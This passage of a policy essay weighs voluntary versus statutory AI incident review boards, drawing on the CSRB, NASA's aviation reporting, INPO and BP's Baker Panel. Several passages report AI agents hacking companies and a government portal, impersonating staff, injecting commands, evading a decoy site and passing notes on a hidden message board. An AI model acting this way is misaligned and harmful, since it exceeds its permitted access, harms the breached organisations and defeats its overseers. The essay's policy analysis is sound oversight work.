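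It is hard to say how much of this was due to the board. Microsoft announced its main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, only about three months into the board's review. In January 2024 it disclosed another breach, by a different group that the US government links to Russian intelligence, and this would also have pushed it to act. The board's report probably added pressure, but Microsoft had already begun to respond and might have written a similar memo anyway. Nadella's memo was also only an instruction to employees, who may not have fully carried it out.

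### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation offers separate evidence that people admit mistakes when they are safe from punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential accounts of errors and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA does not regulate them, and its staff remove names before adding a report to a public database. FAA rules forbid the FAA from using the reports in enforcement cases. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system has received well over a million reports, and many describe errors that nobody else would have noticed.

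The system is an imperfect parallel for a review board, however. Its reports come from individuals, who, unlike companies, have no share price to protect. It also excludes accidents and crimes, so its promise of protection generally does not cover the kind of events a review board would investigate.

More important, a federal regulation requires the FAA to honor this protection, and pilots file partly because the FAA could otherwise punish them. Two of the claims for a voluntary board therefore conflict. A board without a statute can start quickly, but nobody can promise a company that its admissions to that board will stay out of court. The CSB's statute offers some protection of this kind, but the CSRB had no statute. It hid the identity of many of its sources, which its Microsoft report lists only as "Anonymized." That works for a peripheral witness, but it could not work for Microsoft,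 whose mistakes the report was about.

### Voluntary reporting in AI

Some AI leaders now cite aviation as a model. On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology and that the industry should learn as much as it can from each one. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named the FAA and the NTSB as examples to copy. Neither agency relies on voluntary cooperation alone.

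A voluntary board may be the only option for now, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in regulating AI. When Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called to "pace the frontier," David Sacks, an adviser to the president, told developers to go ahead and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

The day after Altman's speech, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how it investigates and discloses cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The framework came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior from the previous six months. No US law required this. But OpenAI decides what to report and when, and its timing had already drawn criticism. A week earlier, Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about its agents' takeover of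 the German wiki for many months before telling the public.

Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, two much smaller organizations, provide a better example. In October 2026, Trajectory, a company that tests AI models, gave a group of agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the website of Epoch, a research group, which had none. They probed for hidden parts of the site, impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title, and tried to slip commands into its database. Twice, when Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and found their way back to the real one.

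Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three such events and reports that the agents reached no private data. Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day in November. Neely points out that no regulator had asked for them. Trajectory wrote about its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. OpenAI's terms kept organizational causes of this kind out of METR's review. Epoch proposed that anyone running such tests should get informed consent, monitor the agents throughout and publish a full report.

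Neely accepts that two reports are limited evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect. He argues that they reported honestly because each was certain the other would publish. If he is right, voluntary reporting is seriously limited, because many failures have no second party to report them. Hugging Face could disclose the attack on its own systems in July, but only OpenAI could disclose the message board that its agents had been using since May.

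### One cooperative company

Of the CSRB's three reviews, only the Microsoft review required a company to account for its own failure. The evidence therefore comes from one cooperative company, and Microsoft had unusual reasons to cooperate. The State and Commerce Departments were its customers as well as victims of the breach, and the board answered to the same government. The government could also use its purchasing power, and the board recommended that officials consider contracts requiring cloud providers to report attacks by foreign states. An AI developer that sells little to the government would have less at stake.

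The board also had sources other than Microsoft. The State Department had its own records of the intrusion. The government had served legal process on the US company that hosted the hackers' server and obtained a copy of the server's disk, which the FBI and CISA analyzed. So even this voluntary review drew on work by agencies that could compel evidence, and Microsoft would have taken a real risk by telling the board something false.

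Microsoft cooperated fully with the board but shared less with organizations that had less leverage. The Commerce Department asked for the company's internal logs so that it could make its own damage assessment. It received only some of them, so its assessment was incomplete. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it could confirm more details of the intrusion, and it gave CISA only limited access to its forensic work on the hackers' systems. This happened during the months when Microsoft was supposed to be helping its customers recover.

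The claim that refusing makes a company look guilty is the least tested of the four, because Greene describes no company that flatly refused the CSRB. The board seems to have thought that suspicion alone would not be enough. It recommended that CISA check every year which security practices the major cloud providers had adopted, then publish the results, including any refusals to answer. That would make a refusal public, but customers or officials would still have to act on it. It is hard to point to any consequence OpenAI has faced for giving Congress so few of the key records it wanted after the July breach.

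Greene has reached a similar conclusion about the board he helped design. He considers the voluntary approach relatively successful so far, but can easily imagine a company blocking a review by refusing to meet the board. He would give the board a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with approval from outside officials. He expects the board would rarely need to use this power, since companies would be less likely to resist if they knew it existed.

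## The case for a board with legal powers and independent members

Greene would give the CSRB a limited power to compel cooperation. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want Congress to go further and create a new federal body with legal powers from the start. They made their case in the Guardian in early September 2026, soon after METR published its findings. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reproduces much of the article.

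Arnold and Llerena wrote that when a plane crashes or a chemical plant explodes, government investigators arrive with the authority to compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. After the July breach, Hugging Face went to law enforcement and several attorneys general took an interest, but no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the only people who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

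The proposed body could demand documents and testimony, hire staff able to examine AI systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Developers would get some protection in return. An investigation could open only after a clearly defined trigger and would have to stay within the incident that prompted it. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

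The case for such a board combines three claims. Companies hold back facts that hurt them, so a board needs subpoena power. Whoever sets the scope of a review shapes its findings, so the board needs to choose its own questions. The public won't trust a review that the company arranged, so the board needs members without ties to the company.

### Do companies hold back damaging facts?

There is good evidence that companies are slow to share information about incidents. Johnson reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox.

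The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that the agents had breached, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. The incidents did not become public through the existing reporting laws.

Deliberate concealment by companies is harder to show. OpenAI published the early warnings it had missed, and it gave METR many more transcripts after the first batch proved incomplete. A subpoena might have produced those transcripts sooner. OpenAI also failed to preserve roughly 10% of the agents' activity logs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and a subpoena could not have recovered those.

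At a Senate hearing on the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a subpoena would help investigators in large, complex cases where a company has profits to protect. The Washington Times (2024) reported that another witness disagreed.

One objection is that legal powers could slow information sharing. A company that has just been hacked needs to know within hours what the intruders took, but the responsible company's lawyers will want to check any message to it that might end up in front of a federal board. Kara seems to take this worry seriously, since the brief recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. These usually shield a company from some penalties if it meets set conditions.

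Some proposals in Congress would make it riskier for engineers to speak openly to investigators. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, a person is criminally liable only if they intended to gain unauthorized access. In many of the recent incidents, nobody told the agent to break in. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for hacks by their agents. Whatever the merits of that change, an engineer who might face charges has less reason to speak freely.

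Leaks are another worry. The NTSB already protects trade secrets, but a board that investigated the July breach would hold transcripts showing step by step how agents broke into real companies, and a thief could copy the methods. Secure storage and security clearances would reduce the risk but make it harder to hire outsiders and to publish. OpenAI has the same records and the same duty to guard them, so the extra risk comes from making a second copy.

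### Does the scope decide the findings?

The July review is the best support for this claim. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes, so METR reported little about them. According to Fortune, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

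The problem is wider than one agreement. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* points out that frontier developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents and what information outside researchers and officials receive. A company can therefore honestly answer every question it accepts and still decline the most important one.

Kara credits the voluntary investigations with finding concrete lessons about how to build safer systems, but says their limited scope left important questions open. This seems a fair judgment of the METR review. METR learned a lot about why the agents attacked, but very little about why OpenAI did not stop them.

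A board that sets its own scope could demand records that have little to do with the incident. Arnold and Llerena would prevent this by tying each investigation to its incident, but somebody would still have to decide what belongs to the incident. In July's case, a narrow reading might start when the agents reached the internet on July 8. A broader one would include the notes that agents left one another in May, which OpenAI kept outside METR's window. A company would have good reason to argue for the narrow reading. ExxonMobil made a similar argument when it resisted the CSB's subpoenas after the 2015 accident at its refinery in Torrance, California, and the courts had to settle the dispute.

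Congress could let the board define the incident and let companies challenge its decision in court. This would take longer, but the company would no longer be the first to define the incident.

A wider scope also costs more. Even METR's narrow review used free access to OpenAI's models worth about 3% of the CSB's annual budget. A public board would also have to decide whose models to use, since relying on either the company under review or its rivals is awkward. It could run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but that model would probably be less capable than the ones under investigation.

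The field is also young and has no settled way to investigate an AI system's behavior. METR struggled to check its AI assistants' work, and a government board would have the same difficulty even with more time. In written testimony for the hearing, Herr (2024) noted that understanding why systems fail has always been hard, and that investigations of plane crashes and oil spills can take years.

Herr also recalled that the United States created its first body to investigate civil aviation accidents in the 1920s, while today's NTSB dates from the 1970s. In between, people fought major battles over its membership, size and independence. That history is a reason to start an AI board early, since it will need time to learn, and to expect the first version to get some things wrong.

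### Would the public believe a friendly review?

The claim about trust has the least evidence. Wildeford's comparison is a prediction about how people would react, and the loudest critics of the July review have mostly been journalists and advocates. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying," but it appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI whose readers are not typical of the public.

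Critics of the review's terms did not necessarily distrust the reviewers. Nathan Calvin thought the report ignored OpenAI's organizational failures, but he said the researchers had done a good job. The investigators did not work for OpenAI and took no fee from it. This suggests that replacing a board's industry members with outsiders would not be enough if the company could still choose the questions.

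In the passages that Common Dreams reproduces, Arnold and Llerena focus on legal powers and expertise and say little about members' ties to industry. Critics of the CSRB argue more clearly for independent members. In 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House homeland security committee, asked for a review of the board's structure before the government brought it back. He warned that the board had no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest, according to Hanson (2026) in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

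One objection to requiring independent members is that an AI board would struggle to find qualified people without conflicts of interest. The same problem came up in the debate over the Cyber Safety Review Board. Cybersecurity experts often move between government and private companies, and government agencies are clients of the top security firms, The Washington Times reported. The problem may be worse in AI, because few people have trained a frontier model and many of them own shares in the company where they did it.

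Congress could ban current AI company employees from the board and require members to sell their shares, but the board would lose some of the best candidates. A possible compromise is the NTSB's party system, in which company experts explain the evidence but do not vote on the cause. Arnold and Llerena's plan to bring in outside experts would allow something similar, as long as the board still decides the cause.

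A board's ties to government matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has announced a containment failure of its own, as have OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to LawAI. A board that answered to the same officials as the institute would be badly placed to investigate such a failure there.

### Reports, logs and repairs

A subpoena is little use if nobody reports the incident or keeps the records. Most of the seven recommendations in GovAI's September brief deal with these gaps. Policymakers should:

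1. require companies to report near misses as well as completed incidents;
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it;
5. specify which data frontier developers must preserve;
6. test safe harbor arrangements for companies that report early and candidly;
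7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The July breach shows why several of these matter. It began in an internal test and fell below California's reporting threshold. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have known at once whose agent was responsible. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

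The third recommendation is closest to Arnold and Llerena's proposal, though the independent investigator need not be a government board. It could be a private firm if the law gave the firm access and stopped the company under investigation from choosing the questions. The seventh recommendation goes beyond the powers of the NTSB, which can recommend fixes but not require them.

Near misses would add a lot of cases. Kara limits mandatory investigations to the serious ones, but "sufficiently serious" needs a definition, and neither the industry nor the government has an agreed scale for AI incidents. A small board would spend its time on trivial cases if the threshold were too low, and would miss incidents like the June alert at OpenAI if it were too high, since that alert might have looked minor to anyone who didn't know what followed.

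### What advocacy groups asked for

Outside groups began calling for an official investigation before METR had finished its work. On July 31, the last day of METR's first visit to OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen and dozens of other organizations and academics sent Congress a letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They asked Congress to investigate immediately and to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight.

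The signers dismissed the industry's response, a new group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. They argued that voluntary alliances cannot set uniform safety standards, ensure independent evaluation, hold companies accountable after a failure or compel anyone to take part. The last point is plainly true. The others are less certain, since METR carried out a form of independent evaluation with OpenAI's consent.

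Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a separate coalition in writing to the Trump administration. The signers included Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI and Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher. According to MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, they asked for an independent investigation, with help from outside auditors, into how the breach happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting systems were adequate. They also wanted the White House to use the findings to write clear rules for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

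Both letters sought an investigation of one breach, not a permanent board. Public Citizen's plan would provide legal power, because a congressional committee can issue subpoenas. But members of Congress answer to a party and to voters, so a committee is a poor model of independence. The coalition's plan depended even more on politics, because it asked the same administration that had dismissed the CSRB's members for an independent investigation.

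### The bills in Congress

Several bills respond to these demands, but only two would create a board to investigate incidents.

| Bill | What it would create | Evidence after an incident | Who would run it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markey's bill (September 2026) | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | Board can subpoena witnesses | Five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
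| ROOT CAUSE Act (November 2026) | National Cyber and AI Investigations Board | No subpoena power reported | A board inside CISA |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | AI Risk Board and a public incident database | Voluntary reports | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Power to shut down or slow AI models | Companies must report safety incidents | Department of Homeland Security |
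| House reporting bill (June 2026) | Duty to report serious incidents | Companies must report | The federal government |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Reporting duties and outside audits | Companies must report | Developers, auditors and licensed verifiers |

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the board that most resembles the NTSB. Its five members would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and experts in digital forensics. According to Johnson, it could investigate near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight, and it would work separately from regulators and not assign legal fault. A promise not to assign fault is by itself weaker than the CSB's statute, which bars people from using the board's findings in a suit for damages, because a plaintiff could still quote a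 report that assigns no fault.

Markey's board would review hacks that affect federal computer systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face, a private company that hosts models and datasets, does not clearly fall into either category. The breach that prompted much of this legislation might fall outside the board's main job unless Congress or the board read "critical infrastructure" broadly. The rules on appointment and party balance also would not by themselves keep out people with ties to AI companies.

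Representative Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, the bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta reported in November, with Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat. The bill's board would find root causes and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Hanson describes Markey's board as independent and as having subpoena power, but doesn't say either about the ROOT CAUSE board.

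Placing the board inside CISA could revive the worry from the Salt Typhoon review that the agency would give the board information victims had shared with it. That worry would be reasonable unless the law kept CISA's work with victims separate from the board's investigations. The Luttrell–Torres bill does have the advantage of sponsors from both parties.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Risk Board. The board would develop a process for testing which AI capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. It would also write best practices on matters such as cybersecurity, the risk from employees with access to models, and how much developers should spend on safety research. The section that creates the board gives it no power to investigate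 an incident or issue a subpoena.

The heads of NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one board member. The Commerce secretary would add people from outside government, including technical experts who work with AI companies, technical experts who do not, and specialists in testing models. Members could serve up to two three-year terms.

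The conflict rules are more detailed than anything Garbarino found at the CSRB. Members would have to disclose their relevant financial and employment ties publicly and report even the appearance of a conflict. They could not take part in discussions or votes that would "directly and materially benefit" them or their employers, and the board would remove anyone who broke the policy. But an employee of one AI company could probably vote on a standard that mainly burdened a competitor, since the benefit to their employer would be indirect.

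Under Warner's bill, NIST would collect voluntary, confidential reports of incidents elsewhere and publish some of them in a database, with names removed unless those affected agreed otherwise. NIST would have to identify causal factors, including how people had operated or misused the system, but it would consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. The bill's broad definition of a safety incident covers events that materially increase the risk to life, health, property or the environment, even if no harm follows. NIST could therefore receive reports of many near misses, if companies chose to submit them.

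The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House, would require companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend models trained on at least $100 million of computing power. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to Lawfare. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if the government found an unacceptable risk, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Lieu's office. Lawfare also suggested that Washington had shown more interest in reviving AI legislation than in how or why the breach had happened. A shutdown might contain an incident, but someone would still have to find out what caused it.

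Moran had already proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, apparently the bill that PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) covered in June, before the breach. That bill would require developers of advanced AI to tell the federal government about serious safety failures, cybersecurity breaches and other high-risk incidents. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would keep reporting voluntary and have NIST run the program. Either bill could supply a board with cases, but neither bill's reporting rules would show it why a failure occurred.

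The FRONTIER Act relies on outside checks before and between incidents. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to report incidents. Larger developers would also need a yearly independent audit, and the very largest, roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. An auditor that knew a company's systems could be useful after a failure, but it might have approved the safeguard that failed, so a separate board would still have a purpose.

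### Existing laws and a slow Congress

Opponents of new legislation made their case at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fall short before passing new ones. He also worried that a regulation could take two or three years to write and that the technology might look entirely different by then.

The second point is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against a review board. The NTSB does not need a new statute for each type of aircraft, and an AI board could likewise investigate whatever systems companies were using when something went wrong. Congress would have to avoid tying the board's jurisdiction to a particular kind of model.

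Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the committee that the recent hacks trace back to human decisions. People designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, so the law can require them to take reasonable care. Chilson suggested more oversight by Congress and more action by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue deceptive business practices. That would hold companies responsible, but other developers would not necessarily learn what to change. Chilson's point about human decisions also supports the case for a board, because the METR review had no mandate to examine most of those decisions.

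House Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January, when their party takes control of both chambers of Congress, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and disclose their use of AI for research and development, with civil penalties for violations, Johnson reported. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse).

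The bills to create the two investigation boards went to committee, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes them first. Robert Silvers, the CSRB's former chair, told Newsweek that many people in cybersecurity hope the new Congress will take up the Luttrell–Torres proposal. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

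## The case that outside pressure matters more than the board's own powers

Congress may pass none of these bills, which would leave an AI review board with no legal powers of its own. The board could still work if a more powerful institution backed it. On this view, a company cooperates to avoid the consequences of refusing, which can come from a regulator, an insurer or a court as easily as from the board's own subpoena. Microsoft's cooperation with the CSRB fits this account, since the government was both its customer and a victim of the breach.

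If that is right, even a body that an industry runs for itself could be strict. Two American examples come close to testing this. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants for the utilities that own them, and the Baker Panel examined safety at BP's refineries after a fatal explosion. Neither is fully an incident review board, because INPO mostly inspects plants that are running normally and the Baker Panel left the cause of the explosion to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. But neither had subpoena power, and the companies they inspected paid for both.

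### How nuclear utilities police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted a regulator to prescribe strict standards, but it warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It said the industry also had to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose president answers to a board of senior utility executives.

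*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes INPO in detail because the commission wondered whether the oil industry should copy it. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. About a third of each 20-person team worked for INPO permanently, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were on loan for that one inspection and could not come from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies, and they avoided checklists because INPO did not want plants to focus only on ticking boxes.

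INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

INPO kept these grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1, an honor that a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. A second meltdown anywhere would have hurt them all, so the executives had good reason to care about one another's plants. Some offered to lend staff to a struggling competitor.

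The grades also affected insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned insurer that covers damage at the plants themselves, charged well-rated sites lower premiums. Its staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but not take copies. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the National Commission expected the insurer's board to discuss dropping the utility's cover.

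The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant, stood behind all this. INPO met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. But INPO's chief, James Ellis, gave the regulator a smaller role than the backstop theory would suggest. In slides on what makes self-regulation effective, he listed grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates as sources of accountability, and mentioned the regulator only as a body from which INPO should be independent.

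INPO was also well funded. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about seven times what the CSB received for 2026, and it matched industry salaries. That kind of funding lets a board hire staff who can understand what a company hands over, and a board needs such staff even if it has subpoena power.

### Who closed Peach Bottom?

INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters detailing its concerns, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down on March 31, 1987.

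Accounts differ on what prompted the order. The National Commission attributed it to INPO's concerns. Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that the agency acted after confirming information during the first phase of its own investigation. Both accounts could be partly right, because INPO's warnings may have made the NRC quicker to believe what it heard.

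INPO put more pressure on the utility after the shutdown. An industry panel it convened condemned the utility's plan to restart the plant. In January 1988 INPO wrote to a committee of the utility's board and, despite its usual secrecy, asked that the letter be made public. Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group, records that INPO's report called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that the utility's president resigned on February 3. By then the shutdown had reportedly cost the company $58 million.

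I don't think this proves that peer pressure is enough. INPO identified the problem early but failed for more than two years to get it fixed privately. Its criticism ended careers only after the NRC had closed the plant and the company was losing money. The episode supports having a backstop, but it also shows that a backstop has little effect until someone uses it.

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

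US nuclear plants did become safer. According to the National Commission, they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than before, and collective radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. The commission gave INPO part of the credit.

The main study, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that self-regulation transformed the industry after Three Mile Island and treats INPO as a powerful force behind the change. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are a good way to learn how peer pressure worked and how executives felt about it, but cannot easily show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The National Commission relied partly on Rees, so its favorable verdict is not fully independent evidence.

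Regulation is the obvious alternative to INPO as an explanation for safer nuclear plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses that the accident led to more rules and greater enforcement, and credits whatever safety culture the industry had to the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent unexpected reactor shutdowns, because they lose revenue during them. INPO's effect is very hard to separate from these other causes because no group of similar utilities stayed out of it.

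Critics have also questioned how strong the regulator was. POGO, a group that investigates government failures, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. Another 76 remained undone across at least 62 plants. If POGO was right, INPO may have achieved more by itself than the backstop theory allows, or the plants may have been less safe than their statistics suggested.

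Two cases of self-policing without a strong regulator also suggest that outside pressure matters. Electric utilities opposed government rules on toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding the ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons. The Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which its chairman ended in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed." The National Commission picked both cases as warnings, so they are not a fair sample. Still, electric utilities ran both the nuclear and the coal ash schemes, and the coal ash scheme, which had no strong regulator or insurer checking the results, failed.

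INPO's methods have a drawback for anyone who wants a public review board. Executives accept harsh grades partly because nobody outside the industry sees them. A board that published its findings would lose that advantage, but if it kept them secret, the public would have to take its word that the industry was fixing its problems.

### The panel that BP paid for

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) began investigating. After two more serious incidents at the refinery that summer, it issued the first urgent recommendation in its history, asking BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its North American refineries. BP agreed the same day, August 17.

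BP's chief executive, John Browne, appointed the Baker Panel that October, according to Reliable Plant, and the company paid for it. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel, formally the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Its eleven members included retired vice presidents of DuPont and ConocoPhillips, a union safety specialist, a former CSB board member and an MIT professor of safety engineering.

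Under its charter, the panel had to assess BP's safety culture and oversight at all five of the company's US refineries. It was not to assign blame or repeat the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. BP could comment on the report's factual accuracy, but the panel decided the final text.

Its access was much wider than METR's at OpenAI:

- The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, from hourly workers to Browne. No BP lawyer or union representative attended the hourly workers' interviews, but BP's lawyers sat in on those with senior managers. Nobody testified under oath.
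- They reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents.
- They ran an anonymous survey on safety, which 7,451 of 10,298 workers and contractors answered.
- Technical consultants inspected four refineries. At Whiting, Indiana, they found a fault affecting seven of eight pressure-relief devices on one tower. Operators had logged the abnormal readings for two years. BP corrected it quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

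At Texas City, BP asked the panel to use an audit that the company already had to commission under a settlement with OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator. The panel agreed on the condition that its own consultants could observe the audit and do any extra work they thought necessary.

BP refused to hand over legally privileged documents, a few documents it called sensitive, and certain emails. Nobody carried out a general forensic search of its email. The panel had no way to challenge BP's claims of privilege, though it believed BP had acted in good faith.

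But others did have legal power over BP. The company voluntarily gave the panel every document it had produced for the plaintiffs suing over the explosion, because the court case had already forced it to release them. The CSB, which could issue subpoenas, was also investigating the refinery, and OSHA had inspected it. A BP manager who misled the panel would have risked being contradicted by the plaintiffs or either agency.

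The report was severe for one that BP had paid for. The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five refineries. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, rather than the slips and falls that injure one worker at a time. BP had treated declining injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the larger danger. Information about individual refineries disappeared as managers combined it into summaries for their superiors. BP had also not learned from three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

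The panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources for safety to save costs. The CSB had already pointed to corporate cost cutting in October 2006, and had found that executives knew of safety problems at Texas City before the explosion. These findings don't contradict each other, since the panel was asking about intent and the CSB about the conditions that led to the accident. But anyone who read only the Baker report would have missed an important part of the explanation.

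In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible." She had some reason to be pleased, because the report supported the concerns that had led the CSB to request it.

### How much did BP change before Deepwater Horizon?

On January 16, 2007, the day the report came out, BP announced that it would implement the report's ten recommendations. One asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years, receive annual reports from the monitor, and tell the public about progress.

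The monitor's report on 2009 found that BP's US refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones on schedule, but that much work remained before BP had fully implemented the recommendations. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 people.

The National Commission called BP's safety lapses "chronic." It listed Grangemouth, a ruptured gas line on a North Sea platform in 2003, Texas City, and a pipeline leak in Alaska in 2006. It concluded that BP had concentrated on the safety of individual workers at the expense of process safety. The Baker Panel had told the company almost exactly the same thing four years earlier.

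BP's defenders could answer that the panel never looked at drilling. The CSB had asked only about refineries, and the monitor tracked only the changes that followed from that review. BP's drilling record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent, and two contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, contributed to the blowout. The blowout therefore doesn't show that the refineries had failed to improve.

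I think BP probably improved its refineries but did not spread the lessons to the rest of the company. The panel had made the same complaint about Grangemouth and Texas City. The milestones don't show how much safer the refineries became, because they measured whether BP had done what it planned, not whether an explosion had become less likely.

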